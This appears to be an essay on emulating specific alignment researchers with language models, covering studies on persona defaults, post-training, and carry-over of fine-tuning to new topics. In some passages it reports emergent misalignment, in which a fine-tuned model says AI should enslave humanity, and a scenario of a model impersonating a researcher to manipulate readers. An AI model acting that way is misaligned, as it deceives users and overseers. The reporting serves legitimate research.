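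Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study matched the overall population better than any model did. Base models, which have had no post-training, were most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's post-trained models were most like liberal, educated and wealthier people. For example, the base model davinci had a similarity score of 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708 with the same groups.

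The post-trained model therefore scored lower with both income groups, partly because its answers varied little. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, and on contentious topics its answers were close to the most common ones among liberals and moderates. An emulation with this default would caricature a group's opinion rather than reproduce its average.

Telling a model which group to imitate usually helped, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. The models also had no single default across topics. The group a model resembled most overall was the closest one on only 39 to 62% of topics. These models are long obsolete, but an emulation's default on interpretability may still differ from its default on licensing.

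### The assistant character

A chat model is more likely to fall back on the Assistant, the character that post-training produces. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the internal activity of three open models. They told each model to play 275 roles, including editor, lawyer, ghost and pirate, and recorded its average internal activity as it answered 240 questions in each role. They also had it answer the questions as itself.

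The roles differed mainly in how similar they were to the Assistant. Reviewers, analysts and consultants were close to it, while bards, ghosts and hermits were far from it. "Generalist" was among the closest roles in all three models. The traits closest to the Assistant included "calm" and "moderate" in one model and "diplomatic" in another. The most distant traits included "irreverent" and "zealous". Marwick is probably close to the Assistant in profession but not in temperament.

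Models also tend to adopt professional roles only partly. When Lu and colleagues told a model to be a researcher or a lawyer and asked who it was, it typically took on the job but still identified itself as an AI. When told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. After the researchers shifted its internal activity away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. These questions were about identity, so they don't show whether a model playing a researcher also gives the Assistant's views on policy.

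Shifting the activity toward the Assistant did change what models proposed. When Llama 3.3 was told to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, it normally suggested vandalism and cyber attacks. With the shift, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Some models refused slightly more often, but in most cases the model still answered, with a harmless proposal instead of a harmful one. An emulation could make a researcher's radical policy views milder in the same way, and the user would see no refusal that might raise suspicion.

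Outright refusals may be rare. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1 to 2%, even though developers had encouraged the post-trained models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. The study's multiple-choice format probably reduced refusals, and a chatbot writing freely has more room to hedge.

The wording of a request may also affect how Assistant-like an emulation's reply is. Lu and colleagues ran long conversations with models that had no assigned role, and found that the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was. Technical questions and well-defined tasks kept the models close to the Assistant, while requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away from it. If emulations behave similarly, asking Marwick for a checklist of licensing thresholds would produce a more Assistant-like reply than asking her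 what she thinks of licences.

The Assistant can also influence text in another voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model had favoured in earlier tests and a harmful task it avoided. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply to it. In their main example, it gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the favoured task and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions, the base model usually treated the two results as about equally likely.

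One possible explanation is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more common in everything the model writes. An emulation could then have Marwick's style and the Assistant's leanings. However, the test used extreme tasks, and a mild leaning on licensing might have much less effect.

### Post-training and human behaviour

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what post-training does to imitation. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to show whether each was an English word. The researchers compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models by measuring how much probability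 each model gave to the response that each person actually made.

The base model did better in almost every comparison. On average, it led models trained to follow instructions by 0.11 standard deviations and models trained to reason step by step by 0.14. These gaps are small by the usual convention, which counts 0.2 as a small effect, but they have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

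Post-trained models also tend to give less varied answers, which would lower their scores even if their most likely answer were still right. Binz and colleagues checked this by measuring how often the most likely answer matched the person's. If reduced variety were the whole explanation, post-trained models should have done at least as well on this measure, but they did worse.

The gap was largest in language and reasoning tasks. For reasoning, the paper suggests that base models reproduce people's mistakes and that post-training replaces these with correct answers. An emulation of Marwick might correct an error she would have made. Users who want good advice would welcome the correction, but it would mislead anyone trying to learn what Marwick thinks.

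Adding personal information to the prompt didn't close the gap. The researchers put questions and answers about each participant before the transcript, covering age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and was about as small for base models as for post-trained ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of adding forty papers of argument, though. Each transcript also covers a whole session, so the model may already have been able to infer most of the useful information from a person's earlier responses.

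Other training can have the opposite effect. The researchers also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of these experiments. On tasks outside its training set, it predicted people's responses 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did. The problem is therefore that current post-training aims to produce a helpful and correct assistant. Gwern's impression that GPT-3 had a better grasp of him than much newer chatbots fits this pattern, and builders with access to a good base model have reason to try using it.

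### Schools and famous names

An emulation can also fill in missing answers from a school of thought. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on answers to harmful requests. A larger model had revised these answers to fit one of four outlooks, including consequentialism (judging actions by their results) and Kantian ethics (judging them by rules of duty). In the narrow versions of the experiment, each model's 500 safety examples all came from one category, such as harassment.

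The fine-tuned models then endorsed general statements typical of their school. The narrowly trained consequentialist model, for example, agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with duty-based ones. A few hundred examples of how a school handles one subject were apparently enough to make a model express the school's views on other subjects. If the same happens in emulations, one given Marwick's argument for publishing weights could also adopt the open-model campaign's opposition to licences, although she has never endorsed it.

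Some outlooks carried over to new cases better than others, and Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that this depends on how robustly pretraining represents each one. A school of thought that appears only in a few obscure papers may therefore have little influence on an emulation's answers, even if it was the strongest influence on the researcher's thinking.

There is much less evidence for the influence of a single famous person. In *gwern's shortform*, Gwern proposes asking simulated LessWrong writers, including Yudkowsky and himself, to comment on drafts. He argues that models have already learned a lot about these writers from their training text. He would fine-tune a model on the whole site to counter the blandness of chat assistants, but he concedes that the virtual Gwern might still be less acerbic than the real one. Marwick is less well known than either of them. A model trained on thousands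 of pages by Halloran and forty papers by Marwick could plausibly fill the gaps in her record with his opinions, and fine-tuning might strengthen the effect. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### A field weighted by its text

Halloran's influence would come from how much he writes, and the model's picture of the whole field is weighted the same way. A language model learns from text, so someone who publishes ten times as much on a subject has roughly ten times the influence, whereas a survey counts each respondent once.

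Suppose a field has 100 researchers. The 80 who favour licences have each written two pages on the subject, and the 20 who oppose licences have each written 20 pages. That makes 160 pages in favour and 400 against, so 71% of the text opposes licences, although only 20% of the researchers do. A model that weighted researchers by how much they wrote would treat opposition as the normal view, and an emulation that fell back on that view would regress to a consensus that doesn't exist.

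Differences of this size are common in online writing. *HN Comment Simulator* (Shawwn) supplies the comments of eight well-known users of the technology forum Hacker News for imitating them. The most prolific has written about 79,400 comments and the least prolific about 830. Three of the eight wrote 84% of the total.

What a model learns depends on more than how many pages express each view. Developers filter their data and remove duplicates. Some of the text also reports what most researchers think, and a model can learn this as a fact. Asking a model directly what share of the field favours licences may therefore give a better estimate than asking it to play a typical researcher.

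The closest experimental evidence on the effect of text volume is about AI characters, not researchers. According to Marks and colleagues, an assistant behaves worse when a larger share of its pretraining text describes badly behaved AI, and better when a larger share describes well-behaved AI. Post-training can undo much of this. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), it removed most of the effect on three personality traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). Unequal text volume may therefore matter more in an emulation built on a base model than in one built on a chatbot.

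Some alignment questions have no consensus answer for a model to learn. Suppose half of researchers put the chance that current alignment methods will work on much more capable systems at 10%, and the other half put it at 90%. An emulation might give the average, 50%, which none of them believes, or the view of whichever camp has published more.

When half the field says 10% and half says 90%, Santurkar and colleagues' measure gives these errors the same score. If the model always says 50%, all the probability has to move 40 points to match the field. If it always says 10%, half the probability has to move 80 points, which also averages 40. Any other fixed answer between 10% and 90% gets the same score. A builder has to look at the whole distribution of answers to see whether the emulation has adopted one camp's answer or a midpoint that nobody holds.

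*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) offers a design for comparing language models with expert surveys, which can show what a field thinks. It starts from a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with philosophical statements from 0 to 100%. For each participant, a language model received an academic profile or a description of the person's philosophical beliefs, then rated the same statements. Philosophers could choose one or more of ten named positions on scientific realism, the debate over whether successful theories describe the world as it is, or add their own. In a field this divided, an average answer may describe very few of its members.

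A builder could run a small poll of Marwick's field. If 80% of researchers favour licences, a random sample of 30 would usually give a figure within 14 percentage points of that. This is precise enough to reveal the error in a model's estimate that 71% of the field opposes them.

### Finding an emulation's default

A builder can find out which default an emulation uses by putting the same silent questions to several versions of one model. The Columbia team's comparison of digital twins with blank and demographics-only prompts is a simple precedent. For Marwick, the versions would be:

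- the emulation, with her full corpus
- the model with no corpus and no role
- the model told only that it is an alignment researcher
- the model told only that it is an interpretability researcher who campaigns for open models
- the model told only that it is an ordinary member of the public
- the model told only that it is Viktor Halloran

If every version favours licences, a question about licences can't distinguish them, so the builder should first run the versions without the corpus and keep perhaps forty silent questions on which their answers differ.

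Each version then answers each question fifty times in its own words, and a separate model sorts the answers into positions on a five-point scale. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) used free-text interviews of this kind to compare base and post-trained models. Its automatic judge agreed with an expert at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because that is far from perfect, the builder should check a sample by hand. Paraphrasing the answers before judging would also help keep Marwick's style from influencing the scores. Refusals don't fit on the scale and need a separate count.

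The builder can then use Santurkar and colleagues' method to calculate the distance between the emulation's answers and those of every other version. Because answers vary from run to run, two sets of fifty answers from the emulation itself will differ somewhat. A version counts as a match if its distance from the emulation is no larger than this difference.

The last step is to repeat the test on topics that Marwick did write about, once with the full corpus and once with her writing on the topic removed, and to include her real answers in the comparison. These are invented results, with distances from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (opposite ends of the scale):

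| Compared with the emulation | Silent topics | Covered topics, full corpus | Covered topics, passages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corpus, no role | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Alignment researcher | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Open-model campaigner | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Member of the public | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Halloran | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Marwick's own answers | unknown | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Another fifty runs of the emulation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

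In this example, the emulation reproduces Marwick's views well when her writing covers the topic. Without the relevant passages, its answers are far from her views and close to those of the plain chat assistant. Its answers are similarly close to the assistant's on topics her writing doesn't cover, so the assistant is the most likely source of those answers.

The alignment researcher is only slightly farther from the emulation than the assistant is, at 0.14 against 0.09, so the builder should also compare the two question by question. If the emulation were closer to the assistant on 29 of the 40 silent questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since a difference that large would arise less than 1% of the time if neither version were really closer and the questions were independent. Averages can also hide a mixture, such as an emulation that follows the field on technical questions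 and the assistant on political ones.

If Marwick's papers were in the pretraining text, the model might still reproduce her views after the builder deletes a passage from the prompt, and the test would overstate how well it infers them. The builder can check for this by also testing a version told only that it is Joan Marwick, or by using papers she published after the model's training data ends.

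A match with a default also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because Marwick may agree with the assistant about licences. It doesn't fully distinguish the assistant's views from the field's either. Lu and colleagues found that a chat model told to be a researcher often keeps its identity as an AI, so the "alignment researcher" in the table may be partly the Assistant. Running the same test on the model's base version would help to separate the two. If the emulation's answers on silent topics then moved away from the chat assistant's and toward the poll of real researchers, post-training probably caused the original resemblance to the assistant.

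## Whether training on one person's writing carries over to new topics

If a prompted emulation of Marwick falls back on the chat assistant's opinions, the builder may try fine-tuning the model on her forty papers instead. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, it might teach the model to approach licensing as she would, or it might teach it only her favourite words and the opinions she has already published.

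### What counts as a disposition

Suppose a user asks a fine-tuned emulation of Marwick about the new method for detecting deception, which she hasn't commented on. If the model has learned only her vocabulary, it will give the same verdict as before training, but in her words. Knowing her published positions won't help much either, because none of them is about this method. The emulation will give her answer for her reason only if it has learned her habit of doubting such claims until someone alters the network and checks what happens.

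A disposition here is a tendency that predicts a person's answers on topics the builder removed from the training text. The builder can again delete everything Marwick wrote on a topic, but this time trains the model on the rest before asking it about the deleted topic. Fine-tuning has taught the model one of her dispositions if its answers match hers more often than they did before training, and more often than they would after training on someone else's papers.

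The comparison with somebody else's papers is necessary because almost any training changes a model's answers. For example, an emulation might start giving skeptical answers about every proposal on every subject. That tendency would be consistent, but it would not match Marwick's views unless she were skeptical of the same proposals.

Theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur. Penalizing changes to the model's answers protects the old answers only on questions that training covers. Kang and colleagues' work on unfamiliar examples suggests that a model could learn how often Marwick objects without learning when.

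### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest evidence that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others comes from experiments on bad behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote such code before the training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, compared with 0% for the original. For instance, when asked for philosophical reflections, it said that AI should enslave humanity.

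The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data contained code and no opinions about humanity, so the model can't have been repeating a position from it. Fine-tuning gave the model a tendency that showed up on new subjects, though only in about one answer in five.

*Emergent Misalignment*, the conference paper in which Betley, Tan and colleagues first described the effect, reports that it disappeared when the training examples gave a harmless motive for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. The mixture of possible authors offers a natural explanation. Someone who slips security holes into code without warning is probably malicious or careless, and such a person would give bad advice on other subjects too, while a security teacher who writes the same code on request would not.

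This is encouraging for a builder who has Marwick's forty papers, which are full of reasons. If models generalise from the kind of person who would write a text, they should be able to infer a lot about Marwick from those papers.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined how the effect spreads from question to question. They fine-tuned open models, mainly two 32-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen family, on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice. They tested the models on up to 1,414 ordinary questions of the kind people ask chatbots, with 50 or 100 answers to each. In most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow material, the worse it behaved on other questions. Changing the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned the material equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

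The effect spread unevenly across questions. A fine-tuned model's average harmlessness score could be as low as 73 on one question and as high as 99 on another, with higher scores meaning less harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training affects a question more if the model already represents it similarly to the training prompts. They compared the model's internal activity on the two sets of prompts before and after fine-tuning. Training shifted both in similar directions, and on one of their two measures the shifts were more alike where the model had represented the prompts more similarly beforehand. An emulation's answers on licensing might therefore change a lot or hardly at all, depending on how similarly the model represents licensing and interpretability.

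Zhang and colleagues also mention a related phenomenon, "weird generalization", in which training on other narrow behaviour changes a model's behaviour more broadly. So the effect is apparently not limited to harmful behaviour. But a broad change helps Marwick's builder only if it makes the model's answers more like Marwick's.

### Characters the model already knew

Malicious programmers and reckless financial advisers appear throughout language models' pretraining text, so a model can draw on a character it already has instead of learning one from a few thousand examples. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fits this account, that models learned to behave badly in general more easily than on one subject alone.

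The same mechanism could produce a convincing but inaccurate emulation of Marwick. Trained on her papers, the model might imitate a familiar type, such as the hard-nosed experimentalist who distrusts grand claims and government schemes. The emulation would then have firm, coherent opinions on licensing, energy policy and peer review, but they would be the opinions of that type, and Marwick is worth emulating largely because she doesn't fit a type.

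Zhang and colleagues have some direct evidence on how far a model's earlier state determines the outcome. They scored the pretrained model and its fine-tuned descendants on the same questions and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the two sets of scores, so the pretrained model's behaviour accounted for only about 9% of the variation between questions. Its internal activity was more informative, as a statistical model could predict 20 to 50% of the variation in the later scores from the activity each question produced before the narrow training. The rest must have come from elsewhere, including the training data. The researchers point out that if the starting model determined everything, training it on different narrow datasets would give nearly identical scores, which it didn't.

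Another of their results suggests that some changes have little to do with the content of the training text. They made two training sets from chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, one with the answers users rated highest and one with those rated lowest. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. One explanation the paper discusses for such effects is forgetting, in which new training partly overwrites the good behaviour that post-training instilled and lets older patterns from pretraining return.

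Losing some of the assistant's manner might improve an emulation, but it could also mislead the builder. If the fine-tuned model stops recommending tiered licensing schemes and starts giving blunt opinions, it may seem more like Marwick even if it has only become less like the assistant. A model trained on another researcher's papers would show the same change, which is another reason to include one in the test.

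### Ethical outlooks on removed subjects

Del Pinal and colleagues trained a small model on answers written from different ethical outlooks. They came closer to testing a disposition because they deliberately removed subjects from the training data. They began with a version of the model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. When they trained copies of it on a single kind of harmful request, they filtered out neighbouring subjects. The copies trained on harassment saw no requests that also involved weapons, and those trained on illegal acts saw none that also involved misinformation.

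All of these copies became much safer, both in general and on the removed subject. Even the least successful copy cut its share of harmful answers by about 56 percentage points. This doesn't show that a copy had learned a particular outlook, since a person with any of the outlooks in the study would advise against helping with harassment or weapons. The copies might simply have learned to be good assistants.

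To check this, the researchers asked each copy whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics, on which the outlooks disagree. They then gave it two ranks from 1 to 4. One rank showed how strongly it agreed with its own outlook compared with the other three, and the other showed how strongly it agreed with that outlook compared with the other copies. These are the sums of the two ranks:

| Outlook in the training answers | Trained on many kinds of harmful request | Trained on one kind |
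|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics (acting from good character) | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialism | 8 | 7 |
| Kantian ethics | 6 | 8 |
| Subordination to human authority | 4 | 5 |

If the training had no effect on which statements the copies endorsed, the four scores in each column would average 5. They averaged 6.5 in one column and 7 in the other, so the copies had learned something more specific than good behaviour. The scores are crude, though, because a rank doesn't show how large a difference is. The perfect scores for virtue ethics are also weaker evidence, since the model already tended to agree with virtue ethics before this training.

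Philosophers have written about the three outlooks at the top of the table for centuries, and the model's pretraining data included all of them. The fourth, which the researchers adapted from Aristotle's account of people suited to serving others, is less familiar as a view someone would profess, and it carried over least well. This fits the idea that models generalise best to characters that are familiar from pretraining. But the copy trained on many kinds of request openly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deferring to authority, and its frequent hedging may partly explain its low score.

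Marwick's outlook is less familiar to a model than any of these, because it has no name and no literature apart from her own papers. An experiment with an invented outlook would be better evidence about her case. Researchers could write a combination of principles that no existing school accepts, train a model to apply them to harassment, and test whether it also applies them to weapons.

In the study, the virtue-ethics copy was the safest after training on many kinds of request, but the consequentialist copy was the safest after training on harassment alone. A builder who compares ways of training an emulation by testing them on topics Marwick covered may therefore pick one that does worse than the others on topics she didn't cover.

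### Models of single authors

Projects that train a model on one author should give the most direct evidence, but most of them test the model on subjects the author covered. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked their model of Daniel Dennett ten newly worded questions on themes he had already written about. One of the model's answers that the experts favoured was a standard statement of compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Dennett defended that view for decades, so a model could have produced the answer from his books, or from any introduction to the free will debate.

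The experts saw no answers from GPT-3 without the fine-tuning, so their 51% success rate doesn't show how much of the model's resemblance to Dennett came from the fine-tuning rather than GPT-3's original training. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cautioned that the model's outputs did not reliably represent Dennett's views.

*Beyond Profile* did compare its model with an untrained one. It used 638 essays by Lu Xun, one of the most famous Chinese writers of the twentieth century. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the essays. To help the model connect opinions with the person who held them, they also had it process a third-person version, in which "comparison is the best thing" became a report that Lu Xun discusses the importance of comparison. They then trained it on questions about the essays.

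The trained model answered 88.0% of new four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 78.7% for the untrained Qwen model, so training removed a little under half of the errors. The untrained model presumably scored that high because many of Lu Xun's opinions are widely known or easy to guess from the options. On written answers, the content score rose from 2.83 to 3.21 out of 5, which was no better than GPT-4o's. The largest gain was in rewriting plain sentences in Lu Xun's style, where the style-matching score rose from 0.456 to 0.937.

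One question was why literature in China had not changed much. GPT-4o chose the influence of old-fashioned writers, which is a reasonable guess. The trained model chose the lack of real revolution and progress in the country, which is what Lu Xun argued in the essay. Here, training helped the model give the author's own explanation instead of a more conventional one, but the model had trained on the essay containing that explanation.

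Randomly dividing the questions into training and test sets made the test even easier. Each essay supplied three multiple-choice questions, and 85% of the questions went into training. About 98% of the test questions would therefore have come from an essay that also supplied at least one training question. The questions also covered only what was in the essays, so the scores measure how well the model can identify Lu Xun's published positions, not how it would handle a subject he never wrote about.

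### Style without opinions

Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) kept more material out of training in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*. Their system, StyleTunedLM, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on books by each of ten authors, including Jane Austen and P. G. Wodehouse, and held back other whole books by the same authors. In 88% of cases, a separate program could tell from the model's output which of the ten authors it was imitating. This compares with 69% when the model only had five excerpts in its prompt, and 26% when a chat model was only told to write like the author.

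The fine-tuned models were also only slightly better at predicting the text of the held-back books. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, was on average 7% lower than the original model's. More training text made the models much better at imitating the authors but no better at predicting what they wrote. Going from 35% of the text to all of it doubled the program's success at recognising the author, from 44% to 88%, but left perplexity almost unchanged, at 12.68 and 12.72.

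Even a large improvement in perplexity would be little evidence that a model had learned the author's opinions. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives Marwick's actual view on a yes-or-no question a probability of 90% instead of 10%. This improves its prediction of her book only at the point where she states that view. On the logarithmic scale that underlies perplexity, a 7% improvement across a book of 100,000 tokens is more than 3,000 times as large as the gain from that one prediction. A model could therefore learn all of the opinions in her book, or none of them, with little effect on its overall perplexity.

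StyleTunedLM can learn style while ignoring some of the content. When the researchers excluded people's names from what the Wodehouse model learned, the share of names in its output that came from the training books fell from 50% to 23%, but the program still recognised 90% of the output as Wodehouse. So a close match in style is weak evidence that a model has learned anything else about its author.

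The email assistant Panza separates style from content even more completely. To build it, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn each of a user's old emails into an instruction with just enough information to write the email, such as a request to set up a meeting with Joanne on Wednesday. They then fine-tuned a model to turn the instructions back into the emails. The user decides what to say, so the model supplies only the wording and never has to predict the user's opinions.

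Fewer than 100 emails were enough to produce convincing imitations, even though so few emails can't cover a person's views on most subjects. The fine-tuned models also kept over 98% of the original model's performance on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that light fine-tuning can change a model's writing style while leaving most of its knowledge and reasoning intact. The tests don't measure opinions, but if those also stay mostly the same, a model fine-tuned on Marwick's writing would give the original model's default answer on licensing in a better imitation of her prose.

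The blogger Lydia Nottingham is more optimistic. She fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, on her blog posts and thinks it can give "~my thoughts on topics I haven't considered before". She attributes much of the model's resemblance to her to the posts about her own thinking. This is plausible because such posts describe her habits directly, so the model doesn't have to infer them. She still plans to test whether the model can accurately predict her opinions on unfamiliar subjects.

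A researcher's own impression can't settle whether training on her writing carries over to new topics. If she has never considered a topic, she has no earlier opinion to compare with the model's answer, so she can only decide whether she agrees with it. A fluent argument in her own voice may persuade her of something she would not have thought by herself. She could avoid this by writing down her own answer before reading the model's.

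### A test that withholds a topic

Marwick wrote three papers on the reasoning that models write out. A builder could remove them, along with every passing remark on the subject in her other papers, her blog and her talks, and use the rest to compare five versions of one model:

- a blank version, with nothing by or about Marwick
- a version with the remaining corpus in its prompt
- a version fine-tuned on the remaining corpus
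- a version fine-tuned on the same amount of text by another researcher who often disagrees with the field
- a version fine-tuned on Marwick's full corpus, including the three papers

The last version shows how well the method works when the answers are available. If it does badly too, the problem is in the training or the questions, and the other results mean little.

Here too, the three papers should be newer than the model's pretraining data. Otherwise, fine-tuning on her other papers could make the model more likely to recall these three, and the builder would mistake that recall for a disposition.

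People who have not seen any of the models' answers should next turn the three papers into perhaps 60 yes-or-no questions and record Marwick's answer to each. A small poll of other researchers gives the field's consensus. If Marwick disagrees with the consensus on 20 questions, those 20 matter most, since a model can get the other 40 right by repeating the consensus.

Scoring only those 20 would create a new problem, however. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who disagrees with the consensus must agree with Marwick whenever she disagrees with it too. A model that had learned nothing except to contradict the field would get a perfect score. The builder can catch this by also counting how often each version departs from the consensus on the other 40 questions, where Marwick doesn't. These results are invented:

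| Version | Departs from consensus where Marwick does | Departs from consensus where Marwick doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Prompted, topic removed | 35% | 15% | 20 |
| Fine-tuned, topic removed | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Fine-tuned on another researcher | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned on full corpus | 90% | 5% | 85 |

Fine-tuning on Marwick's papers with the topic left out mostly taught the model to disagree with the field more often. This model scores 60% on the 20 questions, against 35% for the prompted model, but a model trained on someone else's papers does almost as well. The model trained on Marwick's papers also disagrees with the field half the time where Marwick agrees with it. The prompted model disagrees less often but is better at identifying where Marwick would.

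With one answer to each of 60 questions, the standard error of the differences in the middle three rows would be about 12 to 14 percentage points, so one researcher is too few to tell those rows apart. Thirty researchers with similar numbers of questions would reduce the standard error to between 2 and 3 points at best. Using many researchers also makes it harder for a model to succeed by learning one direction of dissent, because the researchers will disagree with their fields in different ways.

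The builder should also repeat the fine-tuning with different amounts of training. Zhang and colleagues usually found a broader effect in models that had learned their narrow material more thoroughly, so a disposition that is absent after a short run could appear after a longer one, but a long run could also add dissent that isn't Marwick's.

A good result would still somewhat overstate how well the emulation handles topics Marwick never wrote about, such as licensing. She chose to write about written-out reasoning, probably because it connects with the rest of her work, and her views on it follow from the same standard of evidence. An emulation that couldn't reconstruct those views from her other papers would be very unlikely to succeed on licensing, and one that could might still fail.

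## What is lost when emulated researchers agree with the field

Most people who want copies of alignment researchers want new ideas from them. A simple argument suggests that they will be disappointed:

- An emulation is worth more than the plain model it runs on only where the two would give different answers.
- On silent topics, the emulation's answers move toward the plain model's.
- New research problems are mostly silent topics.
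- So an emulation adds least on the problems people most want it for.

Almost by definition, an emulation of Marwick is worth the extra work only if it gives different answers from the plain model, which is just as fast and as easy to copy. Different answers aren't enough, though, since a model that contradicts the field at random would also give them.

The claim about topics the researcher hasn't addressed is well supported for prompted emulations. In the worked example, four statements about written-out reasoning reduced the expected squared error in estimating Marwick's view by 80% on that topic and by 7% on licensing. Fine-tuned emulations may differ more from the plain model, but some of their extra dissent may not reflect Marwick's views.

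The weakest claim is that a researcher's writing contains no answers to most new problems. A research project raises dozens of questions, from which control experiment to run to whether the approach is worth a year's work. Marwick's writing implies answers to some of them, as with the new method for detecting deception. An emulation is most useful for questions she never addressed but whose answers follow from what she wrote, since a user can read her papers for the answers she gave outright. A researcher who applies one standard to everything leaves many more such questions than one whose best ideas had little to do with each other.

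### Asking for research from the future

John Wentworth, who writes on the Alignment Forum as johnswentworth, thinks the useful work lies far outside what has already been written. He imagines prompting a language model for one of his own posts from the year 2050. If he only repeats himself until then, the model can write the post easily, but the post won't be useful. A useful post would contain something nobody has worked out yet, so the model would have to generalise far beyond all existing writing.

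A model can also generalise too well. If it forecasts that AI will take over the world before 2050, its best prediction of a "johnswentworth" post from that year is text by a superhuman AI posing as him, presumably to manipulate the reader. Wentworth doesn't know how wide the range is between generalising too little and too much, or whether it is wide enough to be useful. He suggests asking for work from the near future. An emulation that answers as Marwick would today mostly avoids the risk of impersonation, but it still has to generalise beyond what she has written.

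Wentworth nevertheless calls imitation the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", partly because it should do no worse than the researchers themselves would have done. That holds only if the imitation is faithful. An emulation that drifts toward the consensus can do worse than the researcher it imitates on questions where she would have disagreed with the consensus.

His commenters offer two replies. One is that an unlikely situation need not be difficult. A particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is extremely improbable, but a model can easily continue from it. Similarly, a research problem can be new in all its details and still need only reasoning that Marwick has used before.

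The other reply proposes simulating the same short period repeatedly. The simulated researcher starts each round on roughly the same date, with no memory of earlier rounds but with written notes from all of them. The model never has to predict the distant future, and the real researcher can occasionally check whether its predictions are still on track. These checks would matter a great deal because small losses compound. If each round kept 90% of what distinguishes Marwick from her colleagues and replaced the rest with the consensus view, only about 35% would remain after ten rounds.

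The LessWrong commenter felt that a model's comments on his drafts lacked Yudkowsky's "extreme unique insight", which fits Wentworth's worry. This is weak evidence because he knew which comments came from the model and may have been comparing its routine output with the real Yudkowsky's most memorable remarks.

### Ten experts with one opinion

Agreement can do more harm when a user consults several emulations at once. Suppose someone emulates ten alignment researchers, asks each to estimate how well a safety method will work, and averages the answers. Let each estimate have error variance s², and let the errors of any two emulations have correlation c. The average of N estimates then has error variance

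s² × (1 + (N − 1)c) / N

The average of M independent estimates would have error variance s²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the panel is worth:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

Ten emulations are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones if c is 0.2, but only 1.2 if c is 0.8. Adding more hardly helps, because M, the equivalent number of independent emulations, can never exceed 1/c. A thousand emulations with c at 0.8 are equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent ones, which is a problem for plans to run hundreds of virtual alignment researchers and pool their judgments.

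The correlation c is between errors rather than answers, since ten accurate experts would also agree. Real researchers make correlated errors too, because they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. But on a topic the researchers' records don't cover, much of each emulation's answer comes from a default that all ten share, so c is probably higher for emulations than for the real researchers. There seem to be no direct measurements of c.

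Votes can be even more misleading than averages. Suppose a user starts with even odds that a method is safe, and ten experts, each right 70% of the time on this question, all call it safe. If the experts' errors are independent, the odds that the method is safe rise to (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten are repeating one default answer that is right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3.

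A user could easily mistake the second case for the first, because each emulation would argue in its own author's style. The second case can arise even if the builder has made no mistake. As in the licensing example, emulations that each give the most likely answer will nearly always agree, but ten real researchers from a field where 80% favour licences would all favour them only about 11% of the time.

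A user can check where the agreement among emulated researchers comes from by putting the same question to ten invented experts with no corpus. If the invented experts agree as strongly as the emulations of real people, the agreement probably comes from the model.

### How similar are the ideas?

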